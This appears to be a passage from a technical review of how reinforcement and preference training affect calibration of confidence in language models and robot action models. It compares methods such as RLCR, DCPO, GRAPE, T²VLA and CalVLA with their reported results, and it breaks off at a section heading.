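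The guarantee for $w = 1$ also applies to each question separately, whereas a real network may have to get worse at some tasks to improve at others. Suppose one robot policy succeeds half the time from every starting arrangement, and another succeeds 90% of the time from half the arrangements and never from the rest. With accurate confidence, the first scores 0.25 and the second 0.405, although the second completes fewer tasks overall (45% against 50%). Lowering the weight to 0.1 gives the first policy the higher score, at 0.475 against about 0.446.

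### Whether RLCR lowers accuracy

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on HotpotQA questions after removing none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each, so that some were much harder to answer. They also trained separate models on 15,000 mathematics problems. In both cases, RLCR's accuracy was within a percentage point of the accuracy from training on correctness alone, and its calibration error was far lower.

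Some of the improvement came from having the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty. Without that step, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03. The reward accounts for most of the difference between this model and the one rewarded only for correctness, since prompting the latter to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Ma and colleagues disagree that RLCR leaves accuracy intact, arguing that training for accuracy and training for calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. For example, a model that gets half its answers right might have a confidence of 0.95 in the correct ones and 0.85 in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is then 0.90, far above its accuracy of 0.50. The model can lower that average by giving its low-confidence answers more often, but those are mostly wrong.

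This is consistent with Damani and colleagues' theorem, which describes the best possible outcome of training. Ma and colleagues describe the direction of each training step, and a model can take conflicting steps and still reach a good result. How much accuracy suffers therefore has to be measured. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful third comparison because it reports results for both methods retrained on Qwen3-8B, the model that Ma and colleagues used. Each table entry gives accuracy and ECE.

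| Experiment | Correctness alone | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 60.4%, 0.25 | 56.5%, 0.14 |
| Ma and colleagues, programming | 51.4%, 0.29 | 48.2%, 0.19 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, mathematics | 64.2%, 0.32 | 65.3%, 0.14 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, general reasoning | 43.9%, 0.52 | 44.0%, 0.31 |

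RLCR lost more than a percentage point of accuracy only in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Their 60.4% for mathematics comes from a model that didn't have to state its confidence. When the model had to state it, accuracy was 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR. The gap was larger on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. RLCR scored 32.8% and the model that stated its confidence scored 40.0%, but a year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a few problems can change the score a lot.

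The results don't show that adding a Brier penalty consistently lowers accuracy, though it could in a particular training setup. Supervised training before RLCR can also lower accuracy. Damani and colleagues used 500 supervised examples to teach the model to analyse uncertainty before training it with RLCR on mathematics. This slightly improved calibration, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. They suggest that the supervised training may have caused the model to lose some of what it had learned.

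### Keeping the confidence signal away from the answer

If the conflict is real, one response is to stop the confidence reward from acting directly on the answer. In Ma and colleagues' decoupled method, DCPO, the model writes its reasoning and answer first and its confidence in a separate block. The correctness reward then applies only to the answer tokens, and the confidence reward only to the confidence tokens. Both outputs still depend on the same network weights, so some influence between them remains.

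The confidence reward is

$$r_c = -\bigl|\,c - \lambda\,\bar{y} - (1-\lambda)\,y\,\bigr|$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the share of correct answers in the group and $\lambda$ sets how much that share counts. The group average is a steadier target than the result of one answer, while $y$ helps the model distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks with an ECE of 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy was 57.3% and ECE was 0.258. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy (51.5% against 51.4%) and had a lower ECE (0.175 against 0.287). But when Wang, Luo and colleagues retrained the methods, DCPO had no clear advantage over RLCR. DCPO's accuracy on mathematics was 64.7% and its ECE was 0.122, while its ECE on general reasoning was slightly higher than RLCR's.

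The absolute difference in this reward is also an odd choice, because it can favour an inaccurate confidence. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, can't tell which answers are right, and trains with $\lambda = 0.5$. Its targets are 0.7 for correct answers and 0.2 for wrong ones. Reporting the accurate value of 0.4 gives an average error of 0.24, but reporting 0.2 gives an average error of 0.20. A squared difference would favour 0.4. The Brier score is a proper score, meaning that reporting the true probability is always best, but Tan and colleagues note that the reward in DCPO is not proper.

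Yaldiz and colleagues' method separates the two signals differently. Ordinary GRPO trains every token except the decision token, which has a separate cross-entropy loss. The target for that loss is full probability on the chosen option if the decision was correct, and equal probability on all the options if it was wrong, which lowers the model's confidence without teaching it to choose a different option.

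On average, this lowered ECE from 0.133 to 0.085 and left accuracy about the same as under GRPO. But accuracy fell on the common-sense questions used for training, by 2.7 points for the four-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points for the largest. Supervised fine-tuning still had the lowest average ECE, at 0.063.

The method also biases the model towards overconfidence. If a model with accuracy $p$ can't distinguish its correct choices from its wrong ones, the loss with $K$ options is lowest when it gives its chosen option a probability of $p + (1-p)/K$. For a yes-or-no decision with 80% accuracy, that probability is 0.90. The bias would be negligible with OpenVLA's 256 bins. But those bins also determine the robot's movement, so flattening their probabilities after every failure could change what the robot does as well as how confident it appears.

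### Ranking answers and widening the range of confidence

Some methods train the ranking of answers instead of trying to produce accurate probabilities. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, propose one called CAPO. For each pair of a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, let $t$ be the average log-probability per token of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. CAPO minimises

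$$\log\left(1 + e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss changes. The loss is large when the model finds the wrong answer more probable. With $\tau = 0.5$, a pair in the wrong order by 0.5 gets a training weight of 0.73, and a pair in the right order by the same margin gets 0.27. GRPO weights both equally. CAPO also ignores correct answers that the starting model finds very unlikely, since they may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers that it finds very likely, since their reasoning may be nearly right.

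The researchers trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, the smaller model's chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question rose from 0.63 with GRPO to 0.78 with CAPO. The larger model's chance rose from 0.54 to 0.79. CAPO's accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better.

These scores compare answers only within a question, so they don't show whether the model is less confident on harder questions. An average log-probability also doesn't measure how often an answer is correct. A robot trained this way might accurately rank repeated attempts at one task but still give an operator no usable estimate of the chance of success.

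CalibSFT, from Wang, Luo and colleagues, addresses the narrow range of confidences that language models state, which rewards alone may not widen. Before reinforcement learning, the models they examined almost always stated one of a few high values, and gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5. Each value receives a training signal in proportion to how often the model tries it, so a model that states 0.95 in 99% of its answers gets very little feedback about any other value. With RLCR, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

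CalibSFT therefore adds a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning:

1. The starting model answers each question 50 times.
2. Each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result. For a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, the targets are 0.7 for correct answers and 0.2 for wrong ones, which average 0.4.
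3. The researchers sample equally from all the target values, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns the confidence targets for all the answers, but it learns the reasoning only from the correct ones.

They then tested RLCR, DCPO and three other methods, each with and without CalibSFT beforehand, on eight mathematics and eight general-reasoning benchmarks. CalibSFT lowered average ECE and raised AUROC for all five methods on both sets. For RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086, AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86, and accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. On general reasoning, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182. CalibSFT was less effective alone. It lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.344 to 0.142, but it also lowered AUROC on general reasoning from 0.66 to 0.61.

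### What a robot would need

The reward in RLCR is easy to apply to a robot, with $y$ as task success and $c$ as the confidence the robot reports. The first requirement is an output for $c$. Action-token confidence is a poor substitute because training can't lower it without changing the probabilities that select the movement, and flow-matching models don't provide it at all. An extra token or a small additional network could report confidence separately. *VLAConf* has part of this structure. It scores how well a situation matches successful demonstrations, then uses the outcomes of attempts to turn that score into a probability.

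Training also requires labelled outcomes, including failures. LIBERO's success checker supplies the labels automatically, but running 50 attempts per starting arrangement, as CalibSFT does, would take 100,000 rollouts across the 40 standard tasks, which have 50 arrangements each. The repeated attempts also have to vary, so OpenVLA would have to sample its actions instead of executing the most probable one, as it normally does. On a physical robot, someone would have to reset the scene after each attempt and judge whether it succeeded.

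Some robots report confidence throughout an attempt, and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues define a sequential Brier score to assess success predictors over the course of a rollout. Using this score to reward the policy could favour attempts whose outcome becomes clear early. For example, one way of grasping a bottle might succeed 60% of the time but leave the outcome uncertain until the final step, while another succeeds 55% of the time and reveals the outcome almost immediately. With accurate confidence and a weight of 1 on the Brier penalty, the first grasp would receive an average reward of $0.60 - 0.24 = 0.36$ and the second nearly 0.55, so training would favour the less successful grasp. Using the confidence reward to train only the confidence output, as DCPO does, would remove most of this incentive.

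A designer could also use the constrained objective from safety training, maximising task success while keeping the average Brier score below a limit. This carries the same risk as a heavy penalty, because the Lagrange multiplier acts as $w$. If the robot can't meet the limit, the multiplier keeps rising, and once it passes 1, predictable failure scores better than some genuine attempts. For example, a robot that reports the same accurate confidence every time can meet a limit of 0.1 only by succeeding in at least 89% of attempts or in at most 11%. Capping the multiplier at 1 would avoid this incentive, although the robot might then miss the limit.

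A limit on ECE alone would be too easy to satisfy, because a robot can bring its ECE to zero by always reporting its average success rate. A robot that completes only 20% of its tasks would meet the limit by reporting 0.2 every time. Wang, Luo and colleagues make the same point about language models. *SAVOR* (2026), which describes a model that answers questions about images, combines a Brier penalty for each answer with a bonus for low ECE across a group, so the model is still rewarded for distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

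Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a robot action model with a Brier reward or another proper score. *VLAConf* and Francis-Meretzki et al. use outcomes to estimate the chance of success but don't use those estimates to train the policy. In the closest robot experiment, *CalVLA*, Godwin uses successes and failures to change the action-token probabilities themselves, but with a ranking loss rather than a proper score.

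## What reinforcement and preference training do to confidence in robot models

Researchers have trained robot action models on rewards and preferences mainly to complete more tasks or avoid collisions, and have rarely measured how this affects confidence. In the closest available measurement, on a simulated robot arm, confidence and success became more strongly correlated during training. This is encouraging for ranking attempts by confidence, but it doesn't show that the confidence is calibrated, and the training used no human preferences.

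### Preferences between whole attempts

In preference learning for robots, people typically compare two attempts at a task and pick the better one. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) explains that full RLHF is hard to scale on robots because it needs both a reward model and reinforcement learning. DPO avoids both but still needs the paired comparisons.

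Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, adapted DPO to OpenVLA by comparing whole attempts instead of single actions. Each pair consists of a preferred attempt $w$ and a rejected attempt $l$ from the same starting state. The probability of an attempt is the product of its action probabilities, so the loss adds up their logarithms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a^w_t\mid o^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_t\mid o^w_t)} - \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a^l_t\mid o^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_t\mid o^l_t)}\right)$$

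Because the sums are long, a strong preference may require only a small change in each token's probability. An attempt of 100 steps with seven tokens each has 700 tokens. If training multiplies the probability of every token in the preferred attempt by 1.01 and leaves the rejected attempt alone, the first sum rises from 0 to about 7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the modelled probability that the preferred attempt is better rises from 50% to 67%, but an action-token confidence of 0.900 rises only to 0.909. Preference training could therefore sharpen a robot's token probabilities much less than it sharpens a language model's choice between two short answers.

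The loss may also have little direct effect on confidence before the robot moves. If both attempts begin with the same action, the terms for that action cancel.

Although GRAPE is related to RLHF, a program ranks the attempts instead of people. It uses a weighted sum of three scores: whether the attempt succeeded, how well it did on a set of cost functions, and the probability the model assigned to it. To produce the cost functions, a vision-language model divides the task into stages, another model marks key points in the scene, and a language model writes the functions for each stage. Training then pairs the highest-ranked attempts with the lowest-ranked ones, and the updated model collects new attempts for the next round.

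Including the model's own probability in the ranking could reinforce its existing confidence. Between two successful attempts with equal costs, training favours the one the model already found more likely. Including the probability raised average task success in a simulated test from 38.6% to 43.1%. But when Zhang and colleagues removed the success label, average success was only 34.4%, so the model's probability was not an adequate substitute for knowing the outcome.

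GRAPE also has a safety variant, which uses a stricter threshold for collision costs. The table gives success and collision rates.

| Training | Physical robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 34.6% success, 53.3% collisions | 27.5% success, 66.5% collisions |
| Preferences for task completion | 58.5% success, 38.6% collisions | 42.5% success, 59.5% collisions |
| Preferences for safety | 54.3% success, 29.8% collisions | 37.0% success, 46.0% collisions |

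The abstract's 37.44% reduction in collisions is the average of the two relative reductions from the model trained only on demonstrations. That model is the wrong baseline for judging how much safety preferences reduce task success, because the preference-trained models also learned from their own attempts. Training on preferences for safety rather than task completion lowered success by 4 to 6 percentage points and collisions by 9 to 14. The trade-off is plausible, but its size is uncertain because distinguishing a 4-point gap from chance would take roughly a thousand attempts per model.

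GRAPE's main experiments measure success, grasping, collisions and the number of steps. They show that preference training can improve behaviour, but not whether it makes the model's confidence more accurate.

### Learning from human corrections

Later methods use people more directly, often by letting an operator take over when the robot is about to fail. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces HAPO, which trains token-based models to prefer corrective actions over the ones that led to failure. Different tokens may represent almost the same movement, so HAPO converts them back into continuous actions to decide how much weight each comparison gets. For flow-matching models, *NeurRAFT* (2026) describes FlowPRO, which builds preference pairs from human interventions on a physical robot.

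*BEE* (2026) uses corrections to estimate how closely the robot should follow a person. A separate model predicts the correction and how much it would vary in each dimension of the movement. If operators always lower the gripper by the same amount but turn the wrist in different ways, training keeps the robot close to the predicted height and constrains the wrist less. The predicted variation reflects uncertainty about what an operator would do, not about whether the attempt will succeed.

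In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare attempts and also give reasons for their choices, such as safety, smoothness or predictability. The method combines the resulting human reward with the task reward, so the robot may learn to prefer a smooth attempt even when a jerky one would succeed equally often.

These methods are designed to improve performance, stability, efficiency or safety, rather than to match confidence to success. Training on corrections might still reduce any overconfidence, because it concentrates on moments when the robot was going wrong. For example, a robot might give a probability of 0.95 to closing its gripper too early and, after training on corrections, give 0.95 to lowering the gripper first. It would then succeed more often with the same confidence. But it would be just as confident when making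 a mistake that nobody had corrected.

### Confidence and success during training

The most direct measurement comes from *Trust Your Instincts* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Its method, T²VLA, trains a robot on its own attempts without telling it which ones succeeded. The method relies on an analysis of 2,000 LIBERO attempts by a version of OpenVLA-OFT that outputs action tokens. Attempts with a higher average log-probability per action were more likely to succeed. The pattern also appeared in another token-based model, and on LIBERO-10 when the policy succeeded only about 17% of the time.

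Each round of training has four steps.

1. The robot attempts the same instruction eight times, and the most confident attempt becomes a reference.
2. A pool keeps the five most confident references found so far.
3. Each attempt receives a reward for moving like the references, with an alignment step that allows for differences in speed.
4. GRPO updates the policy using these rewards and a KL penalty.

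An attempt's reward for resembling one reference is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance between the aligned movements divided by the length of the longer attempt. An identical attempt earns 1, and one with $d = 0.25$ earns 0.8. The final reward combines similarity to the current reference with similarity to the closest reference in the pool.

T²VLA raised OpenVLA-OFT's average success on LIBERO from 91.0% to 97.2%. An earlier method that rewarded actual success reached 99.1%. It also worked with flow-matching models, improving π0 from 57.7% to 81.9%, for example. For these models, Chen and colleagues calculated a likelihood from the denoising steps.

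Chen and colleagues compared three versions of OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial to check whether confidence became less useful during training. The correlation between confidence and success was 0.58 at the start, 0.80 at step 100 and 0.86 at step 200. They concluded that the ranking did not weaken and that no overconfidence emerged over this period.

The rising correlation supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion about ranking, but the model could still be overconfident, with confidence exceeding its success rate. They acknowledge that their method requires only a useful ranking, not a calibrated probability.

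Training can strengthen the correlation between a robot's confidence and its success while making it more overconfident. Suppose a robot reports 0.7 confidence on half of its attempts and succeeds in 80% of them, and reports 0.5 on the other half and succeeds in 40%. Its average confidence equals its 60% success rate, and the correlation is 0.41. After training, it reports 0.99 on the first group and succeeds in 95%, and reports 0.95 on the second and succeeds in 45%. The correlation has risen to 0.55, but average confidence is now 0.97 against a success rate of 70%.

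The size of the reported correlations also calls for caution. If Chen and colleagues calculated them from the success rates of groups of attempts, the correlations would be higher than for individual attempts, because averaging removes much of the noise. The later versions may also have failed rarely. In the main experiment, success on Spatial reached 97.7%, which would leave about a dozen failures in 500 attempts.

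T²VLA averages confidence over the entire attempt, including any part after the robot misses an object or gets stuck. The average can help sort finished attempts, but it isn't available to an operator deciding whether to let the robot start.

The reward makes the result even harder to extend to RLHF. T²VLA trains the robot to resemble its own confident attempts, which may itself strengthen the link between confidence and success. Training on a human preference for smooth movements, or under a safety constraint like the one in SafeVLA, would favour different behaviour.

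### When higher confidence stops helping

Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding confidence directly on LIBERO-Long. The success rate rose from 86.5% to about 90% around epoch 60, then fell to roughly 84% or 85%. They suggest that the reward penalised some good attempts only because other attempts had higher probabilities.

The success rate ended only slightly below its starting level. But if training raised the model's confidence, as the reward encouraged, then it made the model overconfident, since success did not improve. The experiment measured success rates and not calibration, so it did not test this directly.

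T²VLA had a larger problem when the starting policy was weak. When Chen and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT only one demonstration per task, T²VLA raised success by 20 to 24 percentage points on three LIBERO suites but lowered it from 17.3% to 11.0% on the Long suite. In one group of eight attempts, the attempt with the highest confidence score covered only a short early part of the movement, while others that went further scored lower. The model was more confident in the familiar early stages than in the later ones, so training encouraged it to stop early.

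This happened even though confidence still correlated with success in LIBERO-10 attempts at a similar success rate. Even with a correlation across many attempts, the most confident attempt in a small group may not be a good one. If every attempt had an independent 17.3% chance of success, about 22% of groups of eight would contain no successes, but T²VLA would still choose a reference from each of those groups.

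### Attempts that become more alike

Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of a robot's behaviour. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) took a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on a single demonstration and trained it further with GRPO on LIBERO-Object. They used a video model to measure how similar the attempts looked. Similarity rose steadily throughout training, while success levelled off early, below the level it could have reached.

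A further experiment tested whether the lack of variety was slowing learning. In one run, the robot made 1,024 attempts per training step, but training used only the 512 most varied ones. This worked as well as using all 1,024 and much better than using 512 ordinary attempts. The full ExToken method sorts demonstrations into six types of behaviour and gives the robot a token for one of them before each attempt. With the same number of attempts, it averaged 98.2% success on LIBERO, compared with 96.8% for ordinary GRPO.

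More similar attempts don't necessarily mean that the robot is overconfident. Suppose a robot can approach a bowl from the left, which works 95% of the time, or from the right, which works 55% of the time. At first it chooses each side half the time and succeeds in 75% of attempts. If training makes it always choose the left, its success rate rises to 95%, and a confidence close to 1 would overstate its chance of success by only about 0.05. If training made it always choose the right, its attempts would be equally similar, but the same confidence would be too high by about 0.45.

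The later part of Kong and colleagues' experiment is more worrying because, once success has levelled off, further narrowing can raise token probabilities without any improvement to justify them. In language models, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that greater entropy loss went with worse miscalibration. It is unknown whether the same happened in the robot experiment, because Kong and colleagues compared how the attempts looked, not their probabilities. A robot can make nearly identical movements while its token probabilities remain moderate.

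### A separate estimate of progress

Action probabilities need not be a robot's only source of confidence. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to judge how well a task was going. The model, also called π∗0.6, is a flow-matching model from Physical Intelligence that learned to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso on physical robots.

The value network predicts how many steps remain until success from the camera images and the instruction. Each step subtracts 1 from the score, success subtracts nothing, and failure subtracts a large penalty. Amin and colleagues rescale the result so that 0 means success and values near −1 mean a very long or failed attempt. During training, they label an action "positive" if it improves on the predicted value by more than a set threshold, and "negative" otherwise. They always label human corrections "positive".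 The policy receives the label as part of its input, so the robot can then act with the label set to "positive".

On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In the examples Amin and colleagues show, the predicted value falls when the robot makes a visible mistake. This makes the value more useful for noticing trouble than a high probability for the next movement, but it isn't a probability of success because it also depends on speed. On a task with a limit of 1,000 steps where failure counts as −1, a robot certain to finish in 500 more steps has a value of −0.5, and a robot with only a 55% chance of finishing in 100 steps has nearly the same value.

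The network predicts a distribution over 201 possible values, so one could test whether the probability it gives to the lowest values matches the failure rate. The training data could bias that estimate because they include human demonstrations and attempts by earlier versions of the policy, whereas an operator needs the current policy's chance of success. Amin and colleagues retrain the value network as new attempts come in, which should reduce the bias, but they mainly measure success rate and tasks completed per hour.

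### Why results from language models may not transfer

A robot can often complete a task with any of several slightly different movements. OpenVLA divides each action dimension into bins, and neighbouring bins represent nearly the same action. If the model gives three neighbouring bins probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, its confidence in that dimension is 0.4, even if all three would work equally well.

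How training changes these probabilities depends on the reward. *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding* (2025) examines models that locate objects in images by outputting coordinates. Training concentrates probability on one answer when only that answer earns a reward, but encourages several nearby coordinates when they also earn a large reward. A robot's success reward often resembles the second case, since a grasp a millimetre to one side may work just as well. Results from language models answering questions with one correct option could therefore overstate how much training concentrates a robot model's probabilities.

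A robot's errors also build up over many steps. If each of 100 steps had an independent 1% chance of ruining the attempt, the robot would succeed only 37% of the time. Real robots can sometimes recover, but they can also turn a small error into a large one. *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a worst-case limit on the reward lost to noisy observations and imperfect imitation. The limit contains the factor $L^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $L$ describes how much the robot's surroundings can magnify a small difference in one step. Over 100 steps, this factor is about 2.7 when $L = 1.01$ and about 132 when $L = 1.05$. The actual loss may be far smaller, but small differences between attempts can matter more when a task is long.

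Training also changes what the robot sees. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions before and after training, and its answer to one need not affect the next. But a robot that has learned to approach a mug from a different side will see different images from its second step onwards. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) raises a similar problem for learned simulators, which can become outdated as the policy encounters new situations. The paper calibrates trust in the simulator, not the robot's confidence in success.

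### A fair before-and-after test

A test of how training affects confidence would need to start every model in the same situations and measure confidence in the same way. Chen and colleagues already do part of this in their two-armed tasks, where all attempts in a training group begin with the same objects in the same positions. Such a test could use the following steps.

1. Save a set of starting arrangements, including some that none of the models saw in training, and choose tasks on which the starting model both succeeds and fails fairly often.
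2. From the same starting model, train one version on more demonstrations, one on task success, one on success under a safety constraint and one on human preferences.
3. Show every version the same first image and instruction, and record its confidence before it moves, using the same formula and sampling temperature.
4. Let each version complete the attempt and record whether it succeeded.

The version trained on more demonstrations helps separate the effect of the training method from the effect of additional training. It would also help to train another copy of the model on the same pairs of attempts as the preference-trained version, but with success always preferred over failure. If only the version trained on human choices became overconfident, the raters' preferences would be a likely cause.

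Researchers should report average confidence and success rate separately, as well as ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, because readers who see only confidence could mistake a rise in it for a rise in overconfidence. For example, if training raised average confidence from 0.85 to 0.93 and success from 70% to 85%, the gap between them would fall from 0.15 to 0.08, so the robot would be less overconfident despite being more confident.

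The test would need many attempts. With 500 attempts per model and a success rate near 80%, the 95% margin of error for the difference in success rate between two models is about 5 percentage points. Running all 50 arrangements of each of LIBERO's 40 standard tasks would give 2,000 attempts per model and halve that margin, and comparing results arrangement by arrangement could reduce it further. The test would also need several training runs per method, because two runs of the same method can produce different policies.

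It is fairest to start by comparing confidence before the first movement, when every version sees exactly the same scene. But an operator may also want to intervene later in an attempt, and Zollo and Zemel identify natural points for this by analysing calibration over the course of the task. To compare versions at later stages, a simulator can save scenes from the middle of attempts and restart every version from each one. The saved scenes should come from both the old and new policies, because a test using only the old policy's scenes would miss mistakes in situations that the robot reaches only after training.

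## Training the policy's own confidence on successes and failures

Researchers can also train a robot's confidence directly. Godwin's CalVLA fine-tunes OpenVLA to have higher action-token confidence in attempts that succeed than in attempts that fail. In simulation, the adapted model's confidence distinguished successes from failures much better than before. Average task success fell from 58% to 55%, but the test was far too small to show whether the training caused the drop. Godwin measured discrimination but not calibration, so the experiment doesn't show that the model became less overconfident.

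### Pairing successes with failures

Godwin first ran the unmodified OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the suite on which Zollo and Zemel had found its highest calibration error. The model succeeded from 243 of the 500 standard starting arrangements. Without regard to these outcomes, Godwin split each task's arrangements into 35 for training, 5 for validation and 10 for the final test, or 350, 50 and 100 in total. The test arrangements happened to be easier. The unmodified model succeeded from 58% of them, compared with 46% of the others.

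Each training example pairs an observation from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt at the same task. Both must come from about the same point in their attempts, so their normalised times ($t/L$ for step $t$ of an attempt lasting $L$ steps) can differ by at most 0.02. The pairing makes it harder for the model to lower its loss just by learning which tasks are difficult or how far along an attempt is.

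Attempts at the same normalised time can still differ in progress, though. Step 252 of a successful 280-step attempt and step 468 of a failed 520-step attempt are both 90% of the way through. In the successful attempt, the robot may be putting down its last object, while in the failed one it may still be trying to pick up its first.

Failed attempts often begin with good movements, so Godwin took the failed observations only from the last 130 steps. This makes training less likely to lower the model's confidence in good early actions. The result was 11,378 pairs.

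### The margin loss and the adapters

With $c^+$ for the confidence at the successful observation and $c^-$ for the confidence at the failed one, CalVLA minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \bigl[\max(0,\; 0.2 - c^+ + c^-)\bigr]^2$$

The confidences on the successful and failed observations are both action-token confidences, averaged over the seven dimensions. The loss is zero once the confidence on the successful observation is higher by at least 0.2. If the confidence is 0.85 on the successful observation and 0.80 on the failed one, the gap is 0.15 too small and the loss is 0.15², or 0.0225. If the failed observation's confidence is 0.95 instead, the shortfall is 0.30, the loss is 0.09, and the gradient on each confidence is twice as large.

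CalVLA keeps OpenVLA's original weights fixed and trains low-rank adapters (LoRA) added to its attention layers. Each adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large weight matrix, so CalVLA trains only about 8.4 million parameters, roughly 0.1% of the model's size. But the adapters are part of the network that chooses the robot's movements, so they can change its actions as well as its confidence. The final version uses only the ranking loss, with no term for imitating demonstrations or completing tasks.

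### How well confidence ranked the attempts

During a test attempt, CalVLA averages the confidence over all steps so far. Godwin calculated AUROC at steps 130 and 260 and averaged the two values. The comparison includes three small networks that predict success from the unmodified model's internal features without changing its actions. CalVLA's figures are averages over three training runs.

| Source of the confidence | Step 130 | Step 260 | Average AUROC | Task success |
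|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified OpenVLA, least confident dimension | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 58% |
| Linear readout of its features | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 58% |
| Nonlinear readout, current features | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 58% |
| Nonlinear readout, features averaged over 25 steps | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 58% |
| CalVLA, average over dimensions | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 55% |

Some attempts have finished by step 260 and no longer count, so the higher figure there doesn't mean that CalVLA gets better during an attempt.

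The top and bottom rows summarise the seven dimensions differently. When Godwin used the least confident dimension for both models, AUROC rose from 0.4485 to 0.7327, so the choice of summary doesn't explain the improvement. However, the adapted robot can move differently, see different scenes and fail on different arrangements, so some of its failures may be easier to recognise. Running the adapted model on the images recorded during the original attempts would help separate this effect from a real improvement in confidence.

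The most important comparison is with the linear readout, which multiplies each of 4,096 internal features by a learned weight and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. CalVLA's AUROC was 0.096 higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.0105 to 0.2017, so it is unclear whether CalVLA is better. The intervals for the differences between CalVLA and the two nonlinear readouts narrowly exclude zero.

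On the validation arrangements, the order was reversed. CalVLA scored 0.63, while the linear readout scored 0.70 and the nonlinear ones 0.73 and 0.74. Fifty attempts are too few to settle the question, and Godwin also used them to choose settings. Still, a useful ranking may not require fine-tuning the policy. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) also suggests this, as it finds outcome-related information in the features of many unmodified robot and vision-language models.

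### Why a better ranking is not calibration

CalVLA's loss depends only on the difference between two confidences, so raising both by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't penalize overall overconfidence. A model whose confidence is 0.99 in every successful attempt and 0.79 in every failed one has a loss of zero and a perfect AUROC. If it succeeds 55% of the time, its average confidence is 0.90, which is 0.35 above its success rate.

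The margin also limits how far apart the confidences need to be. If a task has two equally common situations, and the robot succeeds in 90% of attempts in one and 10% in the other, calibrated confidences would be 0.9 and 0.1, a gap of 0.8. But CalVLA's loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.195. A larger gap barely lowers the loss on pairs where the success came from the easier situation, and raises it more on the few pairs where the success came from the harder one.

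Even perfect training with this loss would therefore leave the confidence uncalibrated, unlike training with a proper scoring rule. CalVLA's output could still be useful if someone fitted a calibrator to it afterwards. Godwin lists calibration, alarm thresholds and the effect of interrupting the robot as untested.

### How the training can change an action

The table shows one action dimension with three possible movements. OpenVLA executes the most probable one. Logits are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities.

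| | A | B | C | Selected | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.20 | A | 0.42 |
| After an uneven change | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.20 | B | 0.43 |
| All logits multiplied by 2 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.11 | A | 0.49 |
| All logits multiplied by 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.26 | A | 0.38 |

Temperature scaling multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, which keeps their order, so the robot makes the same movement. CalVLA's adapters can change the order. In the second row, the robot switches from A to B while its confidence hardly changes. The loss doesn't penalize this switch because it uses only the highest probability, regardless of which movement has it.

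Lowering the confidence at a failed observation can make the policy more likely to switch movements, since it often brings the probabilities of the top two closer together. A switch to a neighbouring bin hardly matters, but a switch in the gripper dimension could make the robot drop the object. OpenVLA generates its seven tokens in sequence, so a different first token changes the input for the other six.

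Godwin suggests two further ways in which the training could reduce task success. A failed attempt may include correct actions even near its end, and the training lowers confidence in those too. Raising confidence in one successful way of doing a task may also suppress other ways that work equally well. The experiments don't test either explanation. An easy first check would be to count how often the original and adapted models choose different bins for the same images.

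### Why validation selected no KL penalty

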